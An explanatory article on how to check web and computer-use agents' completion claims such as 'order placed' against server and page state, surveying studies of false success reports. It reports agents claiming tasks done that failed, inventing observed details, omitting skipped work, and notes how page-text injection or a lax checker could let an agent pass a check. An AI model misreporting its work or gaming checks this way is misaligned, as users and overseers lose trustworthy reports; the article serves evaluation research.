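# Checking the Claims of Web and Computer-Use Agents Against Application and Page State

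## What does an agent claim when it says "order placed"?

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software through the same windows, buttons and forms that a person would use. A web agent is one that works in a browser. Users give these agents tasks such as filing an expense form or buying something online. When an agent stops, it normally writes a closing message. That message tends to contain a completion claim, which is a statement that the task, or a named part of it, is done.

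Agents sometimes claim to have completed tasks when they haven't, often enough that researchers now build software to check these claims. The checks use evidence ranging from the database behind a website to a screenshot of the last page. No single source can verify everything that "order placed" can mean, so we need to separate its possible meanings before judging how well a check works.

Suppose a user asks an agent to order two packs of AA batteries for delivery to the office address, and the agent reports that the order is placed.

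### What the agent sees and does

The model receives a view of the screen and returns an action. A separate program, which developers call the harness, performs the action and sends back a new view. OpenAI's guide *Computer use* tells developers to set up an environment that can do both. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* gives Claude models 17 operations, including left-clicking, typing and zooming in, and the developer's own application executes every call. Because the harness executes the actions, it can keep a log of them that does not depend on what the model later writes.

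Many web agents also read the page as text. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* describes a browser tool that supplies the page's structure alongside the screenshot. That structure comes from the Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's internal tree of everything on the current page. Scripts can read and change this tree, according to *Document Object Model (DOM)* on MDN, a reference site for web developers, so a page's contents can change without any contact with the server. The browser derives a condensed tree from the DOM for screen readers, called the accessibility tree. An entry in it has a name, a description, a role such as "button", and a state such as "checked", according to MDN's *Accessibility tree*. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), a paper on web agents, prints a sample from an online shop's administration pages, with numbered entries including a link named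 "SALES" and a button named "Reload Data". On the battery shop's checkout page, the agent would find a button named something like "Place order" and use its number to request a click.

*The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) describes a common interface for web agents. At each step the agent can receive the DOM, the accessibility tree, a screenshot, the addresses of all open tabs and, if the last action failed, an error message. The error message covers a narrow kind of failure, such as a click on a search button hidden behind a menu of suggestions. If the agent successfully clicks the button to place an order but the shop refuses the order, the click raises no error, and the agent has to notice the refusal on the page.

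In the same interface, reporting to the user is another action. A sample script by Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues clicks an "Upvote" button and then sends the user a message announcing the click. Nothing requires that message to match what the click achieved.

### From the click to the parcel

A web application has two halves. The browser displays pages on the user's machine, or the agent's. The server runs elsewhere, applies the shop's rules and keeps the data, usually in a database. What the server holds, whatever the page displays, is the backend state. Browser and server exchange messages in a format called HTTP, and MDN's *Client-server overview* prints real examples of them. A battery order at a typical shop follows the same pattern:

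1. The agent asks for a click on "Place order", and the harness performs it.
2. The browser sends an HTTP request. Because the request should save something, it uses the method called POST, and the form's contents travel in its body as names paired with values: here a product code, a quantity of 2 and an address. A cookie in the request identifies the logged-in customer.
3. The server validates the request. It may check that the login is still valid, that the batteries are in stock and that the address is complete.
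4. If the checks pass, the server adds a row to the orders table in its database.
5. The server returns an HTTP response with a status code. In MDN's example of a user saving a profile, the code is 302, which tells the browser that the submission succeeded and that it must now load another page.
6. The browser requests that page. The server fills a template with data from the database, and the browser displays the result: a confirmation with an order number.
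7. Later, often long after the agent has stopped, the shop collects the payment and dispatches the parcel.

The later steps vary widely among real shops. In Adobe's shop software, according to *Order workflow and processing*, a new order usually starts as "Pending", moves to "Processing" when the shop receives or authorizes the payment, and becomes "Complete" once the shop has booked the shipment. Adobe's *Predefined status* also lists less successful outcomes. If a shop processes orders asynchronously, an order starts as "Received" and becomes "Rejected" if an error occurs during processing. "Pending Payment" means that the shop sent the customer to a payment provider's site and has received no response from the provider. Kibo, another commerce platform, has a status for orders that a customer submitted but that failed validation, according to its *Order Statuses*. In all these cases an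 order record exists, but the shop may never ship the batteries.

Under Amazon's *Conditions of Use & Sale* (2025) for its British site, a customer's order is only an offer to buy. The confirmation e-mail acknowledges that Amazon received the offer, and Amazon accepts it when it dispatches the goods. An agent that reports "order placed" just after the click can therefore claim, at most, that the customer made an offer and the shop received it. It would be unfair to call that report false if the batteries turned out to be unavailable the next morning. Reporting them as "bought" would be unsupported at that point, because Amazon would not yet have accepted the offer.

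Whoever writes a check for this task has to decide which order statuses count as placed. Surely "Pending" counts and "Rejected" doesn't, but "Pending Payment" is a judgment call, though most users would want to know that the shop is still waiting for payment.

### Six propositions in two words

Read generously, "order placed" carries at least six propositions, each with its own best source of evidence.

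| What the claim may assert | Source that could settle it |
|---|---|
| The agent pressed the button. | The harness's log of actions |
| The browser sent the request. | Recorded network traffic, or the server's request log |
| The server accepted the request. | The server's response; for shops that validate later, the order's status |
| The record persists. | A database query; failing that, the order history in a fresh session |
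| The contents match the instruction. | The product, quantity and address in the order record |
| Nothing else changed. | A comparison of the backend state before and after the attempt |

A researcher who controls the website can collect nearly all of this. *Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on web agents, describes a recorder that saves, for each action, the page's address, HTML, accessibility tree and a screenshot, along with every HTTP request and response and the server's log. A customer of a real shop sees only the pages and the e-mails.

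The first four propositions form a chain, and evidence for a later link also supports the earlier ones. If a new battery order is in the database, somebody pressed the button and the server accepted the request. Evidence for an earlier link does not establish the later ones. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of desktop agents for blind users, reports a case where the chain broke early. An agent that had to save a Word document as a PDF opened the export option and selected PDF, but never clicked the final Save button. Even that click would have proved little about whether the file was saved. *VeriCUA: Learning Proactive Verification for Reliable GUI Agent Rewards* (2026) instructs its AI model not to count action history entries such as "saved" or "clicked Submit" as evidence by themselves.

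*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a different paper with the same short name, turns this caution into a general rule. It divides evidence into asserted and attested. The agent's closing message is asserted, and so is a screenshot from before the action, which can show only what the agent was about to do. A screenshot from after the action, a file read or a database query can be attested. Asserted evidence may help a verifier decide where to look, but it can never establish on its own that the agent met a requirement.

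Sun and colleagues also separate persisted state, the data that survives closing the page or program, from volatile state, which exists only on the screen or in memory. Seeing edited text on a screen doesn't establish that it was saved, so a checker has to inspect the file. Similarly, a confirmation page for the batteries doesn't establish that the orders table has a row for them.

A saved order does not prove that the agent placed it. If the user ordered the same batteries last week, a query for "an AA battery order to the office" finds a match even if the agent did nothing. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which proposes a control layer for agents that use graphical interfaces, requires visible evidence that the agent made the requested change, so that an agent cannot claim success on a state that already existed. In a database, a timestamp or a copy of the table from before the attempt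 distinguishes a new order from an old one.

An order record holds the product, quantity and shipping address in separate fields, but comparing them with the instruction requires some interpretation. The shop's database does not label an address as "the office", so the checker's author has to supply that address. And if the shop sells its batteries in bundles of two packs, a quantity of 2 means that four packs will arrive at the office.

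Agents seldom state the sixth proposition, that nothing else changed, yet users take it for granted. An agent that pressed the button twice did place the order, but it also placed a duplicate. *Task-State Governance* calls this requirement non-interference and tests it by confirming in fresh screenshots that protected fields still show their old values. The test covers only fields that someone listed and that appear on a screen. A state difference, the list of all records or files that changed between the start and end of an attempt, can catch changes outside those fields, provided that the comparison includes the right tables. Whoever writes the check must also know which side effects are normal, because a correct battery order may well empty the shopping cart and lower the stock count.

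### A failed task and a true report

Whether the order exists is one question, and whether the agent's message about it is true is another. They combine in four ways:

| | Agent reports the order as placed | Agent reports the order as not placed |
|---|---|---|
| **The order exists as requested** | Successful task, true report | Successful task, false report |
| **The order does not exist as requested** | Failed task, false report ("false success") | Failed task, true report ("honest failure") |

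The names in the bottom row come from *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), which studies failed attempts at customer-service and personal-app tasks. A false success is a completion claim that the application's state contradicts, such as a message about a refund that no record supports. In an honest failure, the agent admits that it could not do the job or hands the customer to a human. Someone who asked an agent to order batteries would wait for them after a false success, but would go to a shop after an honest failure.

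Most benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks for agents, score only the rows of this table. The customer-service benchmark that Advani used awards 1 if the final state is correct and 0 otherwise, so a false success and an honest failure both score 0. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, criticize tests of models that call external tools for the same reason. These tests give an invented answer the same mark as a truthful statement that the tool failed, because neither supplies the correct value. An agent that learns from such a score gets no more reward for admitting a failure than for hiding it.

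The upper right cell is the least familiar, and it includes cases where the agent fails to report that it has finished. In one trace in *Are We There Yet?*, an agent added a new sheet in Excel as asked but did not signal that it was done. It did not recognize that the task was complete, so it kept adding sheets, and these extra sheets were side effects.

Four cells are still too few for many real messages. "I ordered one pack, the second was out of stock" is a true report of a partly failed task. A message that mentions only the first pack is misleading, even though it contains no false sentence. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) separates explicit overclaims from omissions and counts both as misleading. It defines an overclaim as a final message that is contradicted by evidence in the agent's own context. This definition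 requires no judgment about intent, and it also applies to successful tasks. For example, an agent can order the right batteries and falsely add that it compared prices at three shops. Reports of failure can also contain false details. Sethi and colleagues found models that correctly withheld an answer but gave a nonexistent restriction as the reason.

### Checkers, judges and inspecting verifiers

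A verifier is anything that decides whether an attempt succeeded. One kind, a checker, is a program that tests a fixed condition on state, page content or network traffic. For the batteries, it might check that there is exactly one new order with the right product code, a quantity of 2 and the office address. *ComponentBench* (2026), a benchmark of small interface tasks, uses checkers that test the committed end state, so a correct selection fails if the task requires a final "Apply" or "Save" and the agent doesn't confirm it. Someone has to write a condition for each task, and the checker must have access to the state it tests.

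A judge is an AI model that reads the record of one attempt by an agent, called a trajectory, and decides whether the agent did the task. The trajectory contains screenshots or page readings, the agent's actions, and its written messages. A judge doesn't need access to the shop's database or a success condition written in advance. But it can use only what is in the trajectory, which includes the agent's own confident account of what it did.

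An inspecting verifier is an AI model that gathers evidence before it decides, by querying the application or searching the recording. *StateAct* (2026) describes one for desktop tasks. When the agent declares that it has finished, a separate verifier receives the user's instruction and access to the machine, but not the agent's messages or plan. It must find the file or database that the instruction concerns, and it rejects evidence that appears only in a side file the agent created.

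Each of these verifiers can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a failed attempt that the verifier accepts, for instance when a judge accepts the battery order because the shop displayed a thank-you page, although the parcel is going to the user's home. A false negative is a successful attempt that the verifier rejects, for instance when a checker looks for "12 High Street" and the shop has stored "12 High St." The false positive rate is the share of failed attempts that the verifier accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of successful attempts that it rejects.

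The false positive rate is the share of failed attempts that a verifier accepts. The share of accepted attempts that are really failures also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose 80 of 100 attempts failed, 20 succeeded, and the verifier's error rates are both 10%. It accepts 8 of the failures and 18 of the successes, so 8 of the 26 accepted attempts, nearly a third, are failures.

Some verifiers can also abstain. Sun and colleagues' verifier can do so when its evidence is inconclusive, and they count an abstention as a rejection. This can turn good attempts into false negatives but creates no false positives, a sensible trade-off when the accepted attempts will become training examples.

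All these rates require a correct answer for comparison, which researchers call the reference label. It comes from people or from a benchmark's official checker. If an agent reports that it placed the battery order and the official checker finds no order, the agent's claim may be false or the checker may have looked in the wrong place. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) tries to distinguish these cases by independently regrading the attempt and comparing the agent's claim with the new grade.

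## How often do agents report a task as done when it is not?

When a desktop agent fails a task, it usually reports success. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) recorded how an agent ended each of 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday work in desktop programs such as spreadsheets, image editors and browsers. The agent ran on the model Qwen3.7-plus and could end an attempt by declaring it done or failed. The benchmark's checkers determined which attempts had succeeded.

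| | Claimed success | Declared failure | Ended without either | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Solved** | 267 | 0 | 23 | 290 |
| **Failed** | 64 | 0 | 7 | 71 |

The agent ran out of steps in six of the seven failures without a claim, and a content filter stopped it in the other. The 23 solved tasks without a claim probably include 20 impossible ones, which a separate module correctly refused before the agent began.

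The agent claimed success in 64 of its 71 failures (90%), but those 64 made up only 19% of its 331 success claims. A developer can use the 90% rate to judge whether the agent ever reports its failures, while a user who has just read "order placed" needs the 19% rate to judge how likely the message is to be false.

The two rates can move in opposite directions. Kumar and colleagues gave the same tasks to UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much weaker open model. It claimed success in 118 of its 248 failures, which is less than half, yet 55% of its claims of success were false because it failed so often. They also report 142 admissions of failure, but that number is hard to interpret because the model's 214 claims of success and the 147 attempts that hit the step limit already add up to 361. Many of the "admissions" may be attempts that ran out of steps.

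In other counts, close to 90% of failures were reported as successes. In *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026), which tests agents working in parallel on graphical interfaces, the system reported success on 111 of 125 failed tasks. The paper describes the other 14 as honest terminations, but some of these attempts only ran out of budget, which isn't the same as telling the user that the task failed.

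The newest models do much better at the work itself. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) covers 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, which the agents saw only as screenshots. A program checked the saved files item by item, and the best models scored 98%. Across all models, 400 finished attempts lost points, and in 349 of them (87%) the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. Many of these were presumably near misses, because a single wrong cell is enough to lose points, but the user still could not tell from the report that the file had an error.

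The way an attempt ends also affects the count. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), a benchmark of robot control, agents file a report with an explicit field for claiming success, and they are told to file it even when they cannot proceed. False success claims made up between 15% and 34% of failed attempts. The field alone may not explain these rates, because robot tasks differ from web and computer tasks, and some attempts reached their budget limit before the agent could claim anything.

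### When the website misbehaves

Real online shops sometimes time out, lose a form or display a success message too early, while ordinary benchmark sites work as designed. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, reproduced such faults on seven self-hosted websites. They ran each of 519 tasks once on the normal site and once with a fault, and scored both runs by the backend state. Every fault had to be detectable, and a competent user had to be able to work around it.

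On sites with deliberate faults, between 54% and 85% of the runs that six text-reading agents declared finished had failed, depending on the model. Yin and colleagues call this a false-positive rate, but they divide by the number of runs declared finished, so it corresponds to the 19% above, not the 90%. Because the faults were deliberate, readers should not expect more than half of all completion messages to be false on a working shop.

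An agent could take the action that ends a run after explaining that it had given up, so the action alone does not show that the agent claimed success. To separate these cases, Yin and colleagues searched the agent's last piece of reasoning for words such as "saved", "submitted" or "confirmed". Across nine agents, 1,887 runs ended with this action although a required change was missing, and in 1,454 of them the last piece of reasoning contained such a word. A keyword search is crude, but the result suggests that in most of these runs the agent thought it had succeeded, or at least wrote as if it had.

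In one family of faults, which bears directly on the battery order, the browser receives a response that signals success while the server's data stays unchanged. The six agents failed 70% of these runs. In one, an agent submitted a return to an online shop, received the forged response and declared the run finished without opening the order's status page. People did better on tasks that mainly required checking a result. With the fault present, they passed 85% of these on their first attempt in a subset of the tasks, while the six agents passed between 20% and 41% in the full set.

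*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with somewhat older models on ten purpose-built websites. Some of its changes to the sites altered the rules of the interface, so that a button that normally needs one click needed two. In the worst condition, agents claimed 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved, so more than four in five claims were false even if agents claimed every real success. *ClawBench* (2026) describes a false claim on a live site, where an agent reported that it had completed a food order although its request lacked the cart's identifier and the site had recorded no order.

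News coverage of browsing agents can suggest that there is more evidence about false completion reports than there is. In September 2026, TechRadar's *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* covered a study by the company Decodo, under a headline that ends "despite claiming they can". Those claims come from the vendors, not from agents reporting on their own tasks. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *AI agents fail to ace browsing tasks in Decodo test*, Decodo first scored how clearly the documentation of 45 products described ten functions, and then tested selected functions. Purchases and other transactions came last, with an average of 0.43 points out of 2. This is a reason to doubt that agents can complete a purchase, but it doesn't show how often they falsely report having made one.

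### Agents that act through tool calls

Researchers have larger samples for agents that never see a screen and instead call functions, such as one that cancels a flight, and receive structured data in return. Advani collected 9,876 recorded attempts at τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, by models from eight families. Advani matched the agent's closing message in each of the 1,730 failures against two lists of phrases. Wording such as "has been cancelled" counted as false success, while "I cannot" or a transfer to a human counted as honest failure. Messages that matched both lists or neither were ambiguous.

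| Domain | Attempts | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The last three columns show shares of failures. False successes make up about 10% of all attempts in the airline and retail domains combined, and less than 0.5% in telecom.

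Human reviewers agreed with 91.5% of the 200 labels they checked. The phrase lists do not compare an agent's specific claim with the database, so an agent that truthfully reports a refund but makes a mistake elsewhere in the same task can be counted as a false success. Agreement on wording may not reveal these errors.

The same models worked in all three domains, so the difference in telecom must come from the tasks or the setting. In telecom, the simulated customer can also act on the system and see whether a repair worked, while in the other two domains only the agent can change anything. An agent may be less able to report a false success if the customer can check the phone and object. Advani is right to offer this as a hypothesis, because only one domain works this way, it contains 15 false successes, and troubleshooting a phone differs from changing a flight in many other ways.

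The model matters about as much as the domain. Across τ²-bench, false success ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out long reasoning before it answers, but Advani found that this reasoning tended to consist of arguments that the action should have worked, with no check of whether it had.

On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps for tasks such as shopping, payments and music, Advani found that agents reported success in 1,425 of 1,879 failures with an explicit status (75.8%). An agent can end an attempt by writing "success" or "fail" into a database field, so nobody has to interpret its prose. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they always wrote "success" on completion, and also excluded 3,120 attempts that stopped without writing any status. Counting failures without a status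 would lower the share. The models are also old, with GPT-4o among the newest, so the figure is weak evidence about agents in use at the end of 2026.

When agents failed AppWorld tasks, they falsely reported success most often on the easiest ones, in 88% of failures compared with 70% on the hardest. The share was 94.5% for the music app Spotify and 65.2% for Amazon. Advani suggests that failure is harder to hide when a task requires a concrete change, such as placing an order.

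Smyth and colleagues asked twelve newer models to review collections of files and used the record of tool calls to see which files each agent had opened. The test was lenient, since one line unique to a file was enough to count the file as opened. Agents still skipped at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs. The agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs (53%), did not mention the gap in 213, and disclosed it in only 152.

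Models misled users in different ways. Claude Opus 5 made an explicit false claim in 59% of its incomplete runs and disclosed the gap in the rest. Grok-4.6 made explicit false claims in about 10% of its incomplete runs but did not mention the gap in 66%. A benchmark that counts only explicit false claims would rank Grok-4.6 far ahead, although its users would be misled more often. Agents that made false claims also missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file.

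Developers now look for this behavior in their own models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the Claude 5 system cards, the documents released with the models that describe how they were tested. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on claims from subagents, the helper agents it directs, without verifying them. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors in coding traffic. Smyth and colleagues quote no rates from these cards, and coding traffic is a poor guide to how often an agent misreports work done through a screen.

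### Why a false claim is made

If an agent reports that it placed a battery order but the orders table has no new row, the claim is false. The agent may have misread the page, never looked at it, or known that the order failed. The table is the same in all three cases, so a state check cannot show which one happened. Researchers have to read the trajectory to find out, and even that is often inconclusive.

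Misreading is the best documented cause of false completion reports by agents that work from screenshots. Artificial Analysis examined where seven models lost points and attributed 48% to 100% of each model's losses to reading errors. Several of these models lost no points to clicking, typing or saving. An agent that misreads a figure and enters it in a spreadsheet can then report in good faith that it entered the right one, so asking it to be more honest would not prevent the error.

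Sometimes the agent reads the page correctly but the page is wrong, as with the forged responses Yin and colleagues used. Their agents could have found the problem by reloading the order's status, so insufficient checking was also part of the cause.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a clearer case of an agent not looking at the page. The agent was supposed to capture the page after a click. Instead, it waited, captured nothing, and said it could see the reservation details. It then created two calendar entries with a reservation number and flight times, and told the user that the booking was complete.

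Other agents check their work, but they check the wrong thing. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done". Each step it had checked was fine, but it had uploaded the changes to a different branch from the one the requested change was tracking, so the work never arrived. A web agent makes the same mistake when it checks the shopping cart carefully but never checks the order.

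Of the possible causes of a false completion report, the hardest to establish is that the agent knew the task was not done. In the file reviews of Smyth and colleagues, a misread screen cannot explain the false report, because the agent's context shows which files it opened. The model may still have lost track of them, or produced the sentence that usually ends such reviews.

Kumar and colleagues also had the agent's written reasoning. In one failed run, the agent wrote that it should declare the task infeasible, then declared it done. However, its instructions reserved the failure option for unrecoverable errors and told it not to question the module that had judged the task feasible. That module wrongly judged seven impossible tasks feasible. In four of them, the agent recognized in its reasoning that the task was impossible, but deferred to the module and claimed success. The developers'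 instructions had pushed it towards these false claims. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception. Phrases such as "not working" or "try again" appeared in the reasoning in 83% of failed runs but also in 45% of successful ones, so they are an unreliable guide to what the agent believed at the end.

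## What do the final page's address and content prove?

A shop's own pages are the easiest evidence to get about an order, because the customer can open them, while people outside the company normally can't access the database behind them. Many automatic checks of web agents therefore rely on the address in the browser and the content of a page.

The usual model for such checks is *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 812 tasks on self-hosted websites, including a forum, a code-hosting site and a shop with about 90,000 products. Each website runs in a container that holds its code and database. To reset the data, researchers delete the running container and start a new one from the original copy.

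### WebArena's three checks

| Check | What the program reads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer match | The agent's final answer | The customer with the most cancellations must be "Samantha Jones" |
| Address match | The address of the page on which the agent stopped | The address must be that of the list of code changes assigned to the user |
| Page script | The text of named elements on a page | A new forum post must be in the New York forum and contain "a car in NYC" |

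The answer match has three levels of strictness. An exact match accepts only the reference answer, while an inclusion match accepts any answer that contains it. A language model (originally GPT-4) compares the meaning of answers that can be written in many ways, such as "2h58min". Zhou and colleagues inspected 40 of GPT-4's verdicts by hand and agreed with 39. GPT-4 also made no errors on 1,800 generated examples, but these covered only dates and durations in different formats, which are easier to compare than explanations.

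An answer match works well when the user wanted a piece of information, such as the date of their last shampoo purchase. For the battery order, the answer is the agent's claim that it completed the order, so searching its message for "order placed" would establish only that the agent made that claim.

Some WebArena tasks are impossible, and the correct response is "N/A". One is to find a shop's contact number, which the site doesn't provide. GPT-4 recognized 78% of the impossible tasks when it was instructed to stop at them, and 44% without that instruction. But the instruction also made it give up on 55% of the feasible tasks, and lowered its overall success rate from 14.4% to 11.7%. GPT-4 is outdated, but rewarding "N/A" can still encourage an agent to give up early.

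Matching the final page's address works well for tasks whose goal is to reach a page. If the user asks to see a filtered list, reaching an address with the right filter is almost the same as completing the task.

A page script consists of a locator, which retrieves the relevant content, and the text that this content must contain. In the forum task, the checker finds the address of the newest post, opens it and runs a line of JavaScript that returns the text of one element. It then compares the address and the text with the required ones. The locator can also be a database query or a call to the website's API, so WebArena never relied on pages alone.

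A task can combine several checks. According to OpenJarvis' *webchorearena_scorer*, the original program multiplies the three scores, so a zero in any of them fails the attempt.

### A checker for the battery order

Zhou and colleagues mention placing an order as an example of what their checks should verify. A checker for the batteries could look like the one below. It simplifies the task format in the WebArena code of AutoGPT, an open-source agent project with a copy on GitLink. The addresses and element names are invented.

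```
intent:         Order two packs of AA batteries to the office address
eval_types:     url_match, program_html
reference_url:  SHOP/checkout/success
program_html:
  1. url:                address of the customer's newest order
     locator:            text of the element "order-items"
     required_contents:  "AA batteries, single pack" and "Qty: 2"
  2. url:                address of the customer's newest order
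     locator:            text of the element "shipping-address"
     required_contents:  "12 High Street"
```

The reference address requires the agent to finish on the shop's thank-you page. The two scripts then open the newest order and read its items and delivery address.

This check accepts several wrong results. An order for 20 packs passes, because "Qty: 20" contains "Qty: 2". *TimeWarp* (2026), a later benchmark, prevents this by matching only whole words, so "10" doesn't match inside "100". An order for the batteries and a toaster also passes, because the text only has to include the batteries. If the agent pressed the button twice, the newest order is correct and the checker never opens the duplicate. And if the customer's previous order was for the same batteries, both scripts succeed even if the agent did nothing. The customer account in WebArena's shop starts with more than 35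 past orders, so there is always an old order to find. Recording the newest order number before the attempt would solve that problem.

Requiring the reference address can cause the opposite error, failing an agent that completed the task. Suppose the agent places the order and then opens the order history to confirm it. The attempt fails because the final address doesn't match, while an agent that stops at the thank-you page without checking passes. For an order, it is better to leave the address out of the check.

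AutoGPT's version also contains a shortcut, which a comment in the code calls a hack. The program looks for the expected address in the agent's output instead of reading the browser's address, so an agent could pass the address check by writing the address without visiting the page. The program does not yet run the page scripts.

### The page where the agent stopped and a freshly loaded page

In the battery checker, the address match reads the page where the agent stopped. The page scripts instead open the order's page after the attempt, so the browser has to request it again and the server has to produce it.

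The most important distinction in checks that read pages is between the page on which the agent stopped and a freshly loaded one. The page on which the agent stopped is evidence of what the browser displays, which reflects everything that has happened in that tab, including changes scripts have made since the last contact with the server. A freshly loaded order history is evidence of what the server returns when someone asks for the customer's orders. If the batteries are in it, the shop almost certainly has a record of them that does not depend on the agent's browser tab.

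Published descriptions of WebArena's checks often leave this distinction unclear. *Surfer 2* (2025), which presents a computer-use agent, says the page check searches for a "success artifact" in the final page's DOM. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark that follows WebArena's protocol, says the check reads elements of the page after the agent's actions. According to OpenJarvis, the original program first navigates to addresses and then runs its scripts there. Two teams that followed these descriptions literally could both report a WebArena score even though one tested what the browser displayed and the other tested what the server returned.

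The difference matters even more if the agent can run scripts in the browser. One line of JavaScript can add the words "Order confirmed" to the page without sending anything to the shop. A check of that page would find the agent's own text, but loading the page afresh would discard it.

The DOM can contain text that users can't see, even if nobody has tampered with it. Many sites put messages into a page in advance and keep them hidden until they're needed. The script in WebArena's forum example reads the `outerText` property, which leaves out most hidden text. A script that searches the page's entire HTML, as AutoGPT's would if a task named no element, could find a hidden "Thank you for your order" before the agent had clicked anything.

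Even a freshly loaded page may not show everything about an order, because the shop decides which orders and details its pages display. An order history might omit orders that await payment, or list the product without its exact code. The checker also needs the customer's login, and if the shop validates orders only after receiving them, the checker must wait for validation to finish before loading the page.

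### How a page can show an order that the shop does not have

Some interfaces display success before the server has answered. Front-end developers, who write the part of a website that runs in the browser, call this an optimistic update. An "Upvote" button on a forum is a typical case:

1. The user clicks, and a script immediately raises the displayed count from 41 to 42.
2. The browser sends the vote to the server.
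3. If the server accepts the vote, the display stays as it is. If the server refuses it, the script changes the count back to 41, perhaps with an error message.

React, a widely used library for building web interfaces, has a built-in function for this called `useOptimistic`. It displays a temporary value while the request is pending and then returns to the real one.

Until the server answers, the page shows a vote that the server may never record. This can last a fraction of a second on a good connection and much longer on a bad one, and the harness may capture the page during that time. If the developer forgot to program the undo step, the wrong count stays until someone reloads the page. Because payments can fail, shops have good reason not to confirm orders this way, but they may well use it for smaller steps such as changing a quantity in the cart. The agent could then see a quantity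 of 2 and press "Place order" while the server still has 1.

Ordinary benchmark sites rarely create these conditions. In *WAREX*, Kara and colleagues simulated common website failures on WebArena and two other benchmarks, and the agents' success rates dropped significantly. The drop doesn't measure how often the display failed to match the server, since a failed page load can also stop an agent from doing the task at all. But slow and failed responses create more opportunities for a mismatch.

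A browser can also show an old copy of a page. When the user presses "Back", the browser often restores the previous page from memory without contacting the shop. An old copy of the order history can show an order that the shop has since cancelled. It can also omit an order that the agent has just placed, which may lead the agent to order the batteries again. A checker can avoid the browser's stored copies by starting a new session with an empty cache. A new session does not bypass the copies that some websites keep on intermediate servers, but shops normally keep personal pages off those servers.

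Drafts are a simpler problem. Just before the agent presses "Place order", the checkout page may already show the right product, a quantity of 2 and the office address. A script that searches this page for those details finds them all, even though the order hasn't been placed. A fresh load of the order history would show no such order.

If the user asked only for a draft, however, loading the page again can miss a correct result, because the draft may exist only in the open tab. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) excluded tasks such as drafting a message without submitting it from their tests, because they considered them impossible to evaluate.

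Menus and filters can mislead in the same way as drafts. A menu may show the agent's new choice while the table below still uses the old one, because the change takes effect only when someone presses "Apply".

Some thank-you pages are stronger evidence of an order than others. An order number and a list of items suggest that the server has created a record. A generic "Thank you, we have received your request" may be the same for every form on the site, and it doesn't show the quantity or delivery address. Some shops show such a page to anyone who opens its URL, so an agent can reach it without placing an order.

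Messages of this kind still serve as evidence when researchers select training data. Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, used an AI judge to choose successful attempts from 3,000 tasks, keeping 2,322. For each task, the judge received a hint about the expected outcome. One sample hint, "the user should see a confirmation message on the settings page", describes a display, so an attempt can match it even if the site never saved the setting. Another describes a result, requiring a repository to contain a new file with a given name.

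### How a correct order can fail the check

The same page often has several valid addresses, which may differ in the order of their parameters, a tracking code or a slash at the end. A check that compares the whole address rejects all but one of them. Checks for live websites can instead compare just part of the address. Mind2Web-Live, a dataset on Hugging Face of tasks on real websites, includes a task to add the most popular guitar tab to a playlist. One of the task's checks requires only that the address parameter "order" have the value for sorting by popularity. This allows other differences in the address, but sorting the list is only one step in the task, so passing this check doesn't show that the agent added the tab to the playlist.

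Some agents never open the expected page. Chow and colleagues built one that writes a program to call the website's functions, so the browser's address cannot show whether it succeeded. They replaced the address checks with answer checks, which required the agent to report information found only on the target page. These test whether the agent obtained the content, by any route.

A new layout can break a page script. The script finds the delivery address by the name of an element, so if the shop's developers rename that element, the script returns nothing and the check rejects every correct order. A live shop can change its pages on any day, while the software on WebArena's self-hosted sites stays the same. The broken script is easy to notice because the task's success rate suddenly falls to zero.

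Differences in wording are harder to spot because they affect only some attempts. *TimeWarp* ignores differences in capital letters, accents, spacing and quotation marks when it compares answers, and treats "thirteen" and "13" as the same number. That would not help if the shop abbreviates an address to "12 High St." *TimeWarp*'s checks use only the agent's answer, so a website redesign can't break them, but they also can't establish that the website saved an order.

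Such errors tend to make agents look worse than they are, as *AgentRewardBench* (2025) found for rule-based checks in general. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) traced wrongly rejected attempts to strict answer formats, changes that the final rule missed, and unsuitable last actions after the agent had reached a correct result. *WebArena Verified*, a revised version of the benchmark, replaced the simple text comparisons and now checks most navigation and site changes through network traffic, according to ServiceNow's *Evaluation*.

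### Testing whether the agent committed the change

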